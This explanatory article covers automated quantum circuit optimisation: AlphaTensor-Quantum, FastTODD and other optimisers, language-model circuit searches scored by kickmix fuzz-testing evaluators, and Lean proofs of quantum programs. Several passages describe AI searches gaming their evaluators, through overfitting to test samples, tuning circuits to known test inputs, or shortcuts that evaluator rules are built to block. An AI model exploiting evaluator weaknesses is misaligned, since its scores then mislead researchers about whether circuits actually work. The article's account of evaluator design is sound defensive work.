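and the last two products are already available, so three multiplications are enough. Applying the same trick to the halves, and then to their halves, makes the number of Toffoli gates grow as m^(log₂ 3), or about m^1.58.

AlphaTensor-Quantum started from the long-multiplication circuits and reached 3, 6, 9, 13, 18, 22, 29, 35 and 46 Toffoli gates for m from 2 to 10. These counts stay close to the Karatsuba curve. However, nine small sizes can't establish how the gate count grows, and the system produced individual circuits rather than a rule for larger m. For m up to 5, the counts equal a known lower bound for classical circuits, so they are probably optimal.

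Ruiz and colleagues knew of no earlier quantum circuit for this task that grew more slowly than m². Within months, Vandaele (2024), in *Lower T-count with faster algorithms*, derived by hand a Karatsuba-like formula that works for any m. It needs fewer Toffoli gates than AlphaTensor-Quantum's circuits at m = 8 (27 against 29) and m = 10 (42 against 46), but more at m = 5, 7 and 9.

Classical algebra had for years had better formulas for four of the nine sizes. Khoruzhii, Gelß and Pokutta (2026), in *Tensor Decomposition for Non-Clifford Gate Minimization*, use constructions whose counts nobody has improved since 2009 and which carry over to quantum circuits without extra Toffoli gates. They need 15 Toffoli gates for m = 6, 24 for m = 8, 30 for m = 9 and 33 for m = 10. AlphaTensor-Quantum's finding was new as a quantum circuit, but a specialist who had translated the classical formulas would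 have done better at these sizes.

### Circuits that people had already improved

Ruiz and colleagues also tested whether the system could rediscover large savings that experts had already found. They first removed those savings from the circuits by returning every Toffoli gate to its seven-T form and using a second Toffoli gate for every step that experts clear by measurement.

For binary addition, the system started from the Cuccaro adder and took around eight hours to halve the number of Toffoli gates to about n for n-bit numbers, the same as in Gidney's adder. It did this by merging Toffoli gates, without any built-in knowledge of measurement-based uncomputation.

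It also halved the number of Toffoli gates in Hamming weight phasing, again matching the best human design. This technique applies the same small rotation to many qubits by first counting how many of them are 1. In unary iteration, where a binary number selects one operation from a list, the system matched the best known circuits for lists of 8, 16 and 32 operations. The version without gadgets came within three T gates of the human designs at each size, even though those designs use measurement to build each Toffoli gate from four T gates.

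The chemistry test concerned FeMoco, the cluster of iron, molybdenum and other atoms where the enzyme nitrogenase turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia. It is hard to simulate on ordinary computers. A 2021 quantum algorithm for this task, by Lee and colleagues, consists mostly of repeating one block, the walk step. Part of this block, called Select, applies the chosen term of the molecule's energy formula. Ruiz and colleagues optimised portions of Select, and their circuits had the same T-count as the hand-made versions for every setting they tried.

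These circuits were small, with at most ten spin-orbitals (places an electron can occupy) and ten bits of precision per rotation, because everything had to fit into 60 qubits. The test also produced no saving over the published algorithm. Ruiz and colleagues suggest that a T-count reached by two such different approaches may be optimal. They also argue that the system could save researchers hundreds of hours on future designs, which is plausible for building blocks of this size.

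### An independent reproduction

The original experiments used far more hardware than most academic groups have. On average, each experiment used 3,600 actors to play the game, with each actor on its own TPU (Google's machine-learning chip), and another 256 TPU cores to train the network.

In 2025, Zen and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light tried to reproduce the results on a single graphics processor. Google DeepMind had released code for the game and the neural network, but not the AlphaZero or AlphaTensor code used in the original experiments. The released version used a public tree-search library instead. It included tensors for only three small circuits, and it lacked a program for making more and an exact list of the training settings for each experiment. A separate repository now provides code to compute tensors.

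Without gadgets, the T-counts for all three circuits matched the published ones: 7 for Mod 5₄, and 13 for both NC Toff₃ and Barenco Toff₃. With gadgets, Mod 5₄ again matched the published count, at 2, but the other two circuits had T-counts of 12 instead of 4. Since 12 is only one below the count without gadgets, the agent had barely learned to use them. The published solutions for these two circuits each consist of two Toffoli gadgets, or 14 vectors. This is one more than the shortest decomposition, so an agent has to play a longer game to find them.

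Weaker training settings are the most likely explanation. The released code ran 80 simulations per move instead of 800 and trained on batches of 128 positions instead of 2,048, because the original settings needed more memory than the processor had. When Zen and colleagues doubled both the simulations and the batch size, the counts fell to 8 for NC Toff₃ and 10 for Barenco Toff₃. Their agent also trained on one circuit at a time, whereas the original trained on families of related circuits.

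In another experiment in the same study, Zen and colleagues trained an agent only on artificial demonstrations (random tensors with known solutions) and then tested it on the three circuits, which it had not been trained on. It reached all six published T-counts, including both counts of 4, which removes most of the doubt about the results for these small circuits. The team could not test the larger results, such as multiplication in GF(2¹⁰).

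### One agent for many circuits

Zen and colleagues also wanted an agent that could optimise a new circuit without further training. They generated random circuits of CNOT and T gates on 5 to 8 qubits, then trained one general agent on all four sizes and separate agents for each size. They tested the agents on 1,000 new circuits per size.

Their baseline used two conventional programs. PyZX simplifies a circuit by redrawing it as a network diagram, and TODD, an optimiser by Heyfron and Campbell, then shortens the tensor decomposition. The best general agent trained on both demonstrations and its own games. It had a lower average T-count than the baseline at 5 and 6 qubits and stayed ahead at 7, where agents trained on only demonstrations or only their own games fell behind. At 8 qubits, every agent was worse than the baseline on average and beat it on only about 23% of circuits.

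The agents could use gadgets, which TODD cannot, so the comparison probably favoured them. However, the researchers saw a similar decline with size when they turned gadgets off. They think tuning and longer training could improve the results, since they used far less computation than Google DeepMind.

Once trained, the general agent took about 20 seconds per circuit, whereas training a new agent for each circuit took minutes to hours. PyZX and TODD together took about 0.06 seconds on a 15-qubit circuit. With the released code, training time per step grew exponentially with the number of qubits, partly because that code lacks the original's cap on how many moves it samples. Zen and colleagues concluded that AlphaTensor-Quantum is probably worth its computation only for important building blocks that many algorithms share.

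### How conventional optimisers caught up

TODD, short for "third order duplicate and destroy", writes each T gate's vector u as a column of 0s and 1s. It then picks a vector z and adds it, modulo 2, to a group of columns chosen so that the signature tensor stays unchanged. If z is the sum of two columns and only one of them is in the group, the addition makes the two columns identical. Their two T gates then merge into a Clifford gate, so both columns disappear. TODD repeats this until it finds no more pairs to remove.

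Vandaele developed a faster version of TODD called FastTODD. For a circuit with n qubits and m T gates, its worst-case running time grows as n⁴m³ instead of n³m⁵, which is a large reduction because circuits usually have far more T gates than qubits. Vandaele also worked out exactly which groups of columns leave the tensor unchanged. TODD's test missed some of them, so FastTODD has more moves to choose from. On QCLA-Mod₇, FastTODD reached 161 T gates in 41 seconds, while TODD took almost 17 hours to reach 168.

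FastTODD doesn't need to split circuits at 60 qubits. FastTODD found a lower T-count without gadgets on all seven circuits that AlphaTensor-Quantum had split. This supports Ruiz and colleagues' suspicion that splitting had caused their losses. Of the 19 unsplit circuits outside finite-field multiplication, FastTODD tied on 18 and lost on a Hamming-code circuit, with a T-count of 77 against AlphaTensor-Quantum's 73. FastTODD finished most of these circuits in under a second. It was still running after a day on the two largest split circuits, but TOHPE, a simpler algorithm from the same study, had beaten AlphaTensor-Quantum on both in about two seconds.

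Multiplication was the exception. Starting from long multiplication in GF(2¹⁰), FastTODD stopped at 315 T gates, compared with AlphaTensor-Quantum's 196. FastTODD improves an existing decomposition step by step and can get stuck if the starting point is poor, whereas AlphaTensor-Quantum builds a decomposition from scratch and can find a very different circuit. When Vandaele started FastTODD from the hand-derived Karatsuba-like circuit, it reached 207 in three seconds. Vandaele considered the two systems complementary and noted that FastTODD could certainly remove T gates from some of AlphaTensor-Quantum's multiplication circuits, because an even number of T gates is never optimal for them.

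Both systems depend on the extra qubits that replace Hadamard gates. The 8-bit adder has 24 qubits and needs 37 more for this purpose. FastTODD reduced the adder from 173 T gates to 119 with the extra qubits, but only to 170 without them. If the program needed all 61 qubits throughout, the spacetime cost would rise from about 4,100 to 7,300 despite the lower T-count.

Vandaele left out Toffoli gadgets on purpose, objecting that Jones's four-T construction can waste magic states because some protocols prepare a group of CCZ gates together and check them for errors in the same step. For n gates, Vandaele estimates that such a protocol needs roughly 6n raw magic states and the four-T construction 12n, with the same type of error suppression. The objection matters less for the count of two T gates per gadget that Ruiz and colleagues used, since that count already assumes a factory that makes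 CCZ states directly.

### The lowest counts in 2026

Khoruzhii and colleagues at the Zuse Institute Berlin have since matched or beaten AlphaTensor-Quantum with gadgets too. Their method looks for Toffoli gates from the start. It tries to write the cubic part of the phase polynomial as the shortest possible sum of products of three XORs, where each product needs one CCZ gate.

The search has up to three stages. The first replaces one input bit at a time with the XOR of two bits, keeping changes that leave fewer cubic terms. The second collects all terms that share a factor. If that factor is z, their sum is z multiplied by a quadratic expression, and a form of Gaussian elimination finds the fewest products that can represent this expression. Merging xyz and xyw into xy(z⊕w), the saving behind the adder result, is the simplest example. The third stage makes random rewrites that keep the number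 of terms the same, such as

u₁v₁w + u₂v₂w = (u₁ + u₂)v₁w + u₂(v₁ + v₂)w (mod 2)

in the hope of exposing a new shared factor. Other researchers had developed this random walk for matrix multiplication, the problem that AlphaTensor first tackled.

The first two stages matched or beat AlphaTensor-Quantum on every benchmark outside finite-field multiplication except a quantum Fourier transform, which needed separate treatment and ended in a tie. The method improved exactly the seven circuits that AlphaTensor-Quantum had split. It also matched AlphaTensor-Quantum on all 35 additional circuits for addition, Hamming weight phasing, unary iteration and chemistry, in less than a minute each. These results suggest that rediscovering human techniques depends less on reinforcement learning than it seemed to in 2024.

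To lower the T-count without gadgets, Khoruzhii and colleagues expand each CCZ gate into seven T gates and pass the resulting circuit to an improved TODD. TODD's output depends heavily on the decomposition it starts from, so they try about a thousand. The table's FastTODD results for multiplication were obtained from Vandaele's Karatsuba-like circuits, and the newest results for GF(2¹⁰) from the 2009 formulas.

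| Circuit | AlphaTensor-Quantum | FastTODD | Khoruzhii and colleagues | AlphaTensor-Quantum, with gadgets | Khoruzhii and colleagues, with gadgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit adder | 139 | 119 | 117 | 94 | 54 |
| Grover-5 | 152 | 143 | 143 | 66 | 50 |
| Mod-Adder₁₀₂₄ | 762 | 575 | 573 | 500 | 256 |
| QCLA-Mod₇ | 199 | 161 | 153 | 122 | 74 |
| Barenco Toff₁₀ | 83 | 83 | 83 | 32 | 32 |
| Multiplication in GF(2⁷) | 104 | 111 | 101 | 44 | 44 |
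| Multiplication in GF(2¹⁰) | 196 | 207 | 173 | 92 | 66 |

With gadgets, most circuits took less than a minute on one 48-thread processor, although Mod-Adder₁₀₂₄ took over four hours. The counts without gadgets took longer to find, about 54 hours in total for the 26 circuits outside finite-field multiplication. Vandaele still holds one record, having reported 23 T gates for multiplication in GF(2³), compared with 29 for both AlphaTensor-Quantum and Khoruzhii and colleagues.

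Finite-field multiplication remains the hardest case for automatic search. Without help from known formulas, the Berlin program needed 39 Toffoli gates for GF(2¹⁰), fewer than AlphaTensor-Quantum's 46 but more than the 33 in the 2009 construction. Khoruzhii and colleagues consider the standard benchmark set small and mixed, and call for harder, more systematic tests.

They also counted CNOT gates, which AlphaTensor-Quantum does not try to reduce. Across 25 benchmark circuits, its solutions used 52,391 CNOT gates in the optimised block, compared with 17,256 in theirs. This difference would have mattered little when a T gate needed a hundred times the resources of a CNOT, but it could matter a great deal if magic state cultivation brings their resource requirements closer together.

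Other recent work tries to reduce the T-count before a tensor exists. *Quantum Circuit Synthesis Using an Exact T Library* (2026) starts from a program's logic, represented as a network of XOR and AND operations, and replaces parts of it with entries from a library of T-optimal circuits for functions of up to seven variables. For some cryptographic applications, this lowered the best known T-count by up to 40%. Optimisers such as AlphaTensor-Quantum can't easily achieve such reductions once a compiler has fixed the circuit and inserted Hadamard gates and ancillas.

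## Language models that design circuits checked by running them

Optimisers such as AlphaTensor-Quantum and FastTODD start from a finished circuit and preserve exactly what it computes. A large language model can instead write a program that generates a new circuit, perhaps with a different algorithm or fewer digits of precision. The new circuit may not work, and there is no tensor identity to guarantee that it does, so an automatic evaluator tests and scores each proposal. The best designs then become the starting point for the next round.

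### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind introduced *AlphaEvolve*, a general-purpose system of this kind, in May 2025. AlphaEvolve keeps a database of programs and puts some of them into a prompt for Google's Gemini models, which write new versions. The fast Gemini Flash supplies many ideas, while the stronger Gemini Pro supplies fewer but better ones. Evaluators run and score the new programs, and an evolutionary algorithm selects which ones to use in later prompts. AlphaTensor had to train a neural network for each problem, whereas AlphaEvolve improves the programs without retraining the language models. One early result was a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The announcement included no quantum circuits.

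AlphaEvolve's first quantum result came in October 2025 and was unrelated to T gates. In *Quantum computation of molecular geometry via many-body nuclear spin echoes*, Zhang, Cortiñas and colleagues (2025) wanted to simulate a magnetic resonance experiment on Google's Willow chip. The usual method is a Trotter formula, which divides the motion of the atomic nuclei into short steps and applies their interactions one after another within each step. More steps make the formula more accurate but require more gates, and every gate adds noise on a chip without error correction.

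The search began with a simple human-written Trotter program for 15 qubits. AlphaEvolve rewrote the program, and the evaluator simulated the resulting circuits and compared their results with exact ones computed in advance. The language model also received a table showing where in the parameter range the errors were largest. The mean error fell from 10.4% to 0.82%, with at most 792 controlled-Z gates per circuit. The evolved code left out gates that could not affect the measured qubit, reordered the interactions and varied the length of the steps. Researchers had already suggested some of these ideas.

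On Willow, the circuits gave an angle of 40° ± 3° between the two rings of a molecule, in agreement with 41.5° ± 0.2° from a classical simulation. The chip's own error was about 5%, so the hardware was by then a larger source of error than the circuit design. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) later described the circuits as having "10x lower error" than conventionally optimised baselines. But the improvement in the original paper is relative to the simple formula that the search started from, a fairly weak baseline.

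The evaluator needed exact answers from a classical computer, so the method can't yet design circuits for problems that classical computers can't solve. The evolved program also often failed outside the range of its training data. Zhang and colleagues hope that people can read the code and apply its ideas to larger systems.

*LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Algebraic T-Count Optimization* (March 2026) applied a similar loop to AlphaTensor-Quantum's problem. The language model evolves programs that tune VarTODD, an optimiser related to TODD, rather than writing circuits itself. The method tied with the best conventional results on most of the familiar benchmarks. On a large Hamming-code circuit, it reached 631 T gates, compared with 639 for FastTODD and 643 for the method of Khoruzhii and colleagues.

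### Kickmix circuits

A simulation of 15 qubits tracks only 32,768 weights, but each extra qubit doubles that number. *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* (Khattar, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) puts the practical limit for checking general circuits at roughly 40 qubits. Useful error-corrected programs need hundreds or thousands of qubits.

In March 2026, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, got around this limit by restricting the gates. They were estimating what a quantum computer would need to break the 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography behind Bitcoin. Their answer was at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. The circuits belong to a family they called kickmix, which allows four kinds of instruction:

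| Kind | Examples | Effect on one string of bits |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible logic | X (flips a bit), CNOT, Toffoli, swap | Flips or moves bits |
| Phase gates | Z, controlled-Z, CCZ, finer rotations | Changes only the phase |
| Measurement and reset | HMR, R | Sets a qubit to 0, sometimes with a change of sign |
| Classical bit operations | Set or invert a stored bit | Changes ordinary bits, which can switch later gates on or off |

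If a kickmix circuit starts with a definite string of bits, it has one definite string, with a phase attached, after every instruction. The simulator therefore stores one bit per qubit and one phase instead of 2^N weights, and its running time grows only in proportion to the number of gates. Khattar and colleagues built a circuit of 86 million gates in under five seconds and tested it on 102,400 inputs in 150 seconds, using one processor core.

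This shortcut differs from the Gottesman–Knill theorem, which covers only Clifford gates. A kickmix circuit can contain millions of Toffoli gates, but it can't contain a Hadamard gate on its own. That gate would turn one string into two, and further Hadamard gates could keep doubling the number of strings.

On a quantum computer, the same circuit would receive a superposition of many strings. Quantum gates are linear, so the circuit acts on each string separately. If it produces the right bits and the right phase for every string, it also handles every superposition correctly. The test has to include phases because a wrong phase on one string would change how the weights cancel later in the program.

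The HMR instruction is the measurement step of measurement-based uncomputation, followed by a reset to 0. If the helper qubit held f(x), a function of the other bits x, the effect is

|x⟩|f(x)⟩ → (−1)^(b·f(x)) |x⟩|0⟩

where b is the random outcome of the measurement. The simulator picks b at random and keeps track of the sign. If the helper held "x AND y" and the designer forgot the controlled-Z correction, the sign comes out wrong in half the runs in which x and y are both 1. With random inputs that is one run in eight, so the chance that the mistake survives 100 tests is less than two in a million.

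The reset instruction R is meant only for qubits that are already 0. If a circuit uses it on a qubit that holds 1, the simulator flips the sign at random. A language model therefore can't save gates by throwing away unwanted intermediate results, which would be the easiest way to cheat.

### What passing the tests guarantees

A circuit that works on 256-bit numbers has too many possible inputs to try them all, so the evaluator runs it on many random inputs, a method called fuzz testing. In each run, Khattar and colleagues check the input and output bits, the phase, and whether every helper qubit has returned to 0.

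A circuit that fails on a fraction ε of inputs has a (1 − ε)^N chance of passing all N tests. Khattar and colleagues require this chance to be below 2⁻¹²⁸, which limits ε to about 88.7/N for a circuit that passes. By this standard, a circuit that passes 10,240 tests has a failure rate below 1%, and one that passes 102,400 has a rate below 0.1%.

The effect on a superposition can be much larger than ε. The strings on which the circuit fails make up a part of the state with length √ε, since probabilities are squares of weights. At worst, the circuit reverses the sign of this part, which shifts the state by 2√ε. Khattar and colleagues show that the probabilities of any later measurement differ from the correct ones by at most 2√ε. A failure rate of 0.1% therefore allows a difference of about six percentage points.

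That may be acceptable for a block that a program uses only once, but errors can add up over repeated calls. To keep the total error below ten percentage points over 1,000 calls, this worst-case formula requires a failure rate of no more than 2.5 in a billion. Establishing that rate would take about 35 billion successful tests. Real circuits may do much better than the worst case, but the tests alone can't show that they do.

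The guarantee also requires the test inputs to have the same distribution as the inputs in the actual algorithm, and someone has to work out that distribution for each application. For example, the usual formula for adding two different points on an elliptic curve fails when the points are equal. Random tests with 256-bit numbers would almost never hit that case, which is harmless if the algorithm almost never does either. But an algorithm that concentrated its weight on such inputs could fail completely even if its circuit had passed every test.

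These allowances are also useful because they let a circuit leave out a carry that almost never matters or shorten a number that has more digits than the application needs.

If the inputs are short enough, the evaluator can test them all. One of the three benchmarks that Khattar and colleagues published is to design a circuit that computes 1/√x, which simulations of fusion fuel use to calculate the electrical forces between particles. The input has 22 bits, and the evaluator runs each of the 3,133,452 allowed values 64 times to cover different measurement outcomes. A circuit must pass every run. The starting circuit uses 260 qubits and 7,735 Toffoli gates, and the score is a spacetime cost that counts four T gates as one Toffoli gate. The researchers have found better circuits with AI agents but are keeping them secret until a public competition with a $150,000 prize pool ends.

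Babbush and colleagues also kept their circuits secret, because they didn't want to publish a better way to attack cryptography. They instead released a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing the information behind it. The proof shows that they have circuits of the stated size that passed the test on 9,024 pseudo-random inputs. The organisers of a public contest, ecdsa.fail, then used the released simulator to score other people's circuits for the main step of the attack. According to Khattar and colleagues, more than 100 participants, most without a background in quantum computing, used AI agents to reduce the number of Toffoli gates by roughly half.

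The evaluator generates the test inputs from a hash of the circuit file, a kind of digital fingerprint, so any change to the circuit produces a new set of tests. If the test set were public, participants could write circuits that work only on those inputs. Even with the hash, a participant could keep adding pointless instructions until an easy set came up, so Khattar and colleagues mix a secret number into the hash for their competition.

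### The Harvard and Anthropic study

The broadest test of the approach so far used models from the AI company Anthropic. *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026) covers eight tasks from numerical computation, chemistry, optimisation, quantum simulation and number theory. In seven of them, the search found circuits with both fewer Toffoli gates and fewer qubits than the best earlier ones. In the eighth, it found a new design for modular inversion with a better trade-off between Toffoli gate count and qubit count.

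*Claude提出新量子電路，如何省下計算過程的「草稿」？* (林, 2026) reports that the model was Claude Mythos 5. It received a description of each task and wrote circuits in Python. The evaluator checked each circuit's output, phase and workspace, then returned any errors and a score. The score was the number of Toffoli gates multiplied by the number of qubits in use at once. The search followed several designs in parallel and took about 53 hours for a circuit that adds two points on an elliptic curve. People did little beyond writing the initial instructions and occasionally asking the model to explore more widely.

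Modular inversion means finding a number's reciprocal in arithmetic that wraps around at a prime. The inverse of 3 modulo 7 is 5, because 3 × 5 = 15, which leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 7. Elliptic-curve attacks need this operation, and it is hard to make reversible. The new design uses divsteps, a classical method from 2019 that repeatedly updates two whole numbers, f and g, and a counter δ:

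- if δ is positive and g is odd, (δ, f, g) becomes (1 − δ, g, (g − f)/2);
- otherwise it becomes (1 + δ, f, g/2) if g is even, or (1 + δ, f, (g + f)/2) if g is odd.

A reversible circuit can't discard the information about which rule it used, and the result doesn't always determine the rule. For instance, the state (0, 3, −2) could have come from (1, 7, 3), (−1, 3, −4) or (−1, 3, −7). Inverting a 256-bit number takes hundreds of steps, so recording every choice would take hundreds of extra qubits. Gu and colleagues write that divsteps had been impractical for reversible arithmetic until now. As 林 explains, the new circuit calculates some of the earlier choices from the numbers it still holds. It does this where the calculation needs few gates and records the choice where it would need many.

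This is a change of algorithm, which a program that merges T gates in an existing circuit would probably not have found. The size of the other improvements is harder to judge. Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026) puts some of them at "an order of magnitude or more". If that refers to the combined score, reducing qubits and Toffoli gates by a little over a factor of three each would be enough. Some tasks also allowed a small number of failures, so part of a saving could come from removing the parts of the circuit that handle rare inputs. A fair comparison would allow the older circuit to fail as often. The code and the evaluator are public, so readers can check this.

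Anthropic describes Claude as working "largely on its own", but people still made important choices. *Reducing the arithmetic cost of quantum derivative pricing with language-model circuit design* (2026) applied the same workflow to financial calculations and describes who did what. The researchers set the task, the required accuracy, the rules for counting resources and the search budget. In later runs, Claude proposed up to four different designs in words, including how each would clear its intermediate results, before any circuit was written. The code Claude was allowed to read could contain useful mathematical identities, so a good idea in a proposal wasn't necessarily its own.

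### Exact evaluators

A search that runs for days can exploit weaknesses in its evaluator. *Toward Quantum Software Automation* (2026) found that programs evolved on a sample of circuits could overfit to that sample, with the worst results on 22-qubit circuits. *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents* (Crichigno and Flammia, 2026) describes the same problem in the elliptic-curve contest, where searches had tuned approximate circuits to the test inputs.

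Crichigno and Flammia avoid sampling by choosing problems for which a classical computer can decide exactly whether a solution is valid. They freeze the evaluator before the search starts. An AI agent builds the evaluator with a researcher. The evaluator must then get a solved example right, reject deliberately broken solutions and, where possible, reproduce published results.

These checks found serious mistakes. The first draft of one evaluator, meant to compare circuits made of CNOT gates and phase gates, checked only the phases and not the final values of the qubits. It would have passed a circuit that never cleared its intermediate results and so used half the resources a correct circuit needs. Another evaluator left out two of the three parts of an interaction between particles. Such a bug would have been just as damaging in a sampled test, because more samples can't correct a test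 that checks for the wrong thing.

The agents then improved on standard methods in three problems:

| Problem | Quantity reduced | Standard method | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representing particles on a 15 × 15 lattice with qubits | Total number of qubits that the energy terms act on | Jordan–Wigner encoding | 37% |
| Arranging a simulation on a grid of 64 qubits | Swaps between neighbouring qubits | Swap network | 73% |
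| Building eight-qubit phase circuits | CNOT gates | Standard synthesis | Up to 66% |

A good part of these improvements comes from the choice of baseline. For the lattice, the agents reduced the total from 17,025 to 10,749, but another standard encoding already reached 12,020 under the same evaluator, so the improvement over that encoding is about 11%. For the grid, a simple rule had beaten the published method on every example before any agent took part. Crichigno and Flammia disclose both facts. None of the three quantities is a T-count, so we learn more from the results about how to run such a search than about reducing the main resource requirement of an error-corrected program.

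### Circuits that the tests can't reach

Kickmix covers arithmetic, table lookups and decoders, which often use most of a quantum algorithm's resources. Clifford circuits can also be tested by running them, because the Gottesman–Knill theorem shows that classical computers can simulate them efficiently. *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits* (2026) used a language model to design Clifford circuits that prepare logical qubits and move them between error-correcting codes. The circuits matched or improved on several existing designs.

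A complete quantum algorithm usually needs more than either family allows. It has to create superpositions and make them interfere, and its Toffoli or T gates rule out the Clifford shortcut. Khattar and colleagues therefore test only the kickmix block that uses the most resources and estimate the rest with formulas. In their chemistry benchmark, for example, the score includes the resources needed to prepare quantum states. This keeps an agent from reducing the tested block's resource use by moving work elsewhere, but it also prevents the agent from freely redesigning the whole algorithm.

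Test results also apply only to the circuit size tested. If a circuit multiplies 64-bit numbers correctly, the 128-bit version may still be wrong, even if the same Python program generates both. A claim about lists of any length, or about a simulation with thousands of qubits and ordinary quantum interference, needs a mathematical argument. Shirobokov and colleagues began their work on the arcsine function with a kickmix search, then switched to proofs in Lean so that the agents could use gates outside the kickmix set.

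## How a quantum program is specified and proved correct in Lean

A proof can cover every input and, if the theorem is general enough, every size, without anyone running the program. Running it would be of limited help even on a working quantum computer, because existing ways of checking quantum operations are either resource-intensive or reveal only average behaviour (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, *QEDIA*, 2026).

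### Lean and its kernel

Lean is a programming language in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs that a computer can check. A very simple example is

`theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`

The part before `:=` is the statement that, for any propositions p and q, "p and q" implies "q and p". The part after it is the proof, a function that takes a proof h of "p and q" and returns its two halves in the opposite order. Lean treats the statement as a data type and the proof as a value of that type. It therefore checks the proof by checking that the value has the right type, much as an ordinary compiler rejects code that adds a number to a word.

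A small program called the kernel does this checking. It goes through every step of the finished proof, so it doesn't matter how someone found the proof or how unreliable the software that wrote it was. Authors can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and Lean then marks the theorem as unfinished.

Shirobokov and colleagues chose Lean because it already had large libraries for general mathematics (Mathlib) and for quantum information. They built their own library on top of these, with a language for quantum programs, rules for reasoning about the programs, and two methods for counting the resources they use.

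### A small language for quantum programs

A program in this language works on one register of qubits and a finite number of ordinary variables, which hold whole numbers. It can apply a unitary operation (a reversible quantum operation, such as any of the gates described so far), measure, reset the register or update an ordinary variable. It can also branch and loop based on the ordinary variables. Real quantum programs routinely mix quantum and ordinary data, for example when a measurement result decides whether the program applies a correction. Storing the ordinary numbers in qubits would make the quantum state needlessly large.

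Measurement results are random, so a program can be in several branches, each with its own values for the ordinary variables. The library describes the program's state as a table with one entry for each possible setting σ of those variables. The entry Δ(σ) is a density matrix, a standard way of writing a quantum state that may be uncertain. Its trace (the sum of its diagonal) is the probability of that branch. The probabilities add up to 1 if the program always finishes, and any shortfall is the probability that it runs forever.

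### Conditions that are partly true

Hoare logic, which the computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced in 1969, describes what a program does with a triple

{Θ} P {Ψ}

Here P is the program, the precondition Θ describes the state before it runs, and the postcondition Ψ describes the state afterwards. For an ordinary program, the triple means that if Θ holds at the start, P finishes and Ψ holds at the end. An example is {x = 3} x := x + 1 {x = 4}.

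A condition on a quantum state is often true only to some degree. Let |+⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |−⟩ = (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. The state |0⟩ is an equal superposition of |+⟩ and |−⟩, so a measurement that distinguishes these two gives |+⟩ half the time. The condition "the state is |+⟩" is therefore true to degree ½ in the state |0⟩.

The library represents such a condition by a matrix M whose eigenvalues all lie between 0 and 1. Its value in the state |ψ⟩ is ⟨ψ|M|ψ⟩, which also lies between 0 and 1. For "the state is |+⟩", the matrix is |+⟩⟨+|, and the value is the probability that the measurement gives |+⟩. If the program has several branches, their contributions add up to

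E[Δ ⊨ Θ] = Σ_σ tr(Θ(σ)Δ(σ))

where tr is the trace. A quantum Hoare triple is true if, for every initial state, the value of Θ before the program runs is no greater than the value of Ψ afterwards. A branch that never finishes contributes 0 to the value afterwards, so a program can't satisfy a demanding postcondition by running forever.

Values between 0 and 1 can also express that a program is approximately correct. Ren and colleagues do this for a program that should turn |ψ⟩ into U|ψ⟩ with an error of at most ε. Their precondition has the value 1/(1 + ε) when the program starts in |ψ⟩, and their postcondition has the value (F + ε)/(1 + ε), where F is the probability of finding the output in the intended state. The triple requires the second value to be at least as large as the first, so F ≥ 1 − ε.

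Shirobokov and colleagues use a similar idea to define what it means for a subroutine to carry out a unitary U and clean up its ancillas. The subroutine starts with all its ancillas at 0. For every condition M, it must finish with the ancillas at 0 again and M true to at least the degree that U would produce. The degree must in fact be exactly the same, because the requirement also applies to the opposite of M, I − M (I is the condition that is always true). The degrees for M and I − M add up to 1 under U and can't add up to more than 1 under the subroutine, so neither can be larger than it is under U.

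### Working backwards from the result

The proof of a triple starts from the postcondition and works backward through the program. The weakest precondition of a command is the condition whose value in any initial state equals the value of the postcondition after the command has run. No other precondition that makes the triple true has a larger value in any state.

Suppose the program is a single Hadamard gate and the postcondition is "the state is |+⟩", or Ψ = |+⟩⟨+|. For a unitary U, the weakest precondition is U†ΨU, where U† reverses U. The Hadamard gate is its own reverse and turns |+⟩ into |0⟩, so

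H |+⟩⟨+| H = |0⟩⟨0|

and the weakest precondition is "the state is |0⟩". The values agree for other inputs too. If the qubit starts in |1⟩, the precondition has the value 0, and the gate produces |−⟩, for which the postcondition also has the value 0. If it starts in |+⟩, the precondition has the value ½. The gate then produces |0⟩, and the postcondition has the value ½ as well.

If a reset comes before the gate, the gate always receives |0⟩, so the condition "the state is |0⟩" has the value 1 at that point. The weakest precondition of the whole program is therefore the condition that is always true, which means the program prepares |+⟩ from any starting state.

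The library has one rule of this kind for each command:

| Command | Effect | Weakest precondition for Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| skip | Does nothing | Ψ |
| abort | Never finishes | 0 |
| x := e | Stores the value of e in x | Ψ with e in place of x |
| qset | Resets the register to 0 | The value of Ψ in the all-zero state |
| apply U | Applies U | U†ΨU |
| x := measure M | Measures and stores the outcome in x | Σ Mₒ†ΨMₒ over the outcomes o, with x = o in Ψ |
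| P₁ ; P₂ | Runs P₁, then P₂ | The rule for P₂, followed by the rule for P₁ |
| qif b then P₁ else P₂ | Runs P₁ if b holds, otherwise P₂ | The rule for P₁ where b holds, the rule for P₂ elsewhere |
| qwhile b loop P | Repeats P as long as b holds | The limit of the preconditions for 0, 1, 2, … rounds |

Most of these rules come from a quantum Hoare logic that Feng and Ying published in 2021. Shirobokov and colleagues separately defined how each command changes the state when a program runs forwards, then proved in Lean that the backward rules always agree with those definitions. A mistake in the table would have blocked that proof. Lean has general tools for backward reasoning of this kind, but they require any collection of conditions to have an exact "and" and "or". Quantum conditions on even one qubit don't always have them, so the researchers had to write their own tools.

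Loops are useful for repeat-until-success, a technique that saves T gates on some operations. Ren and colleagues verify an example that uses one ancilla to try to apply a non-Clifford gate to a data qubit. Each attempt succeeds with probability ¾, and measuring the ancilla shows whether it did. A failed attempt leaves the data qubit unchanged, so the program can try again. They prove in one triple that the program always stops, with either the gate applied or the data unchanged, and in another that it succeeds within N attempts with probability at least 1 − 4^(−N), or 99.9% for five attempts.

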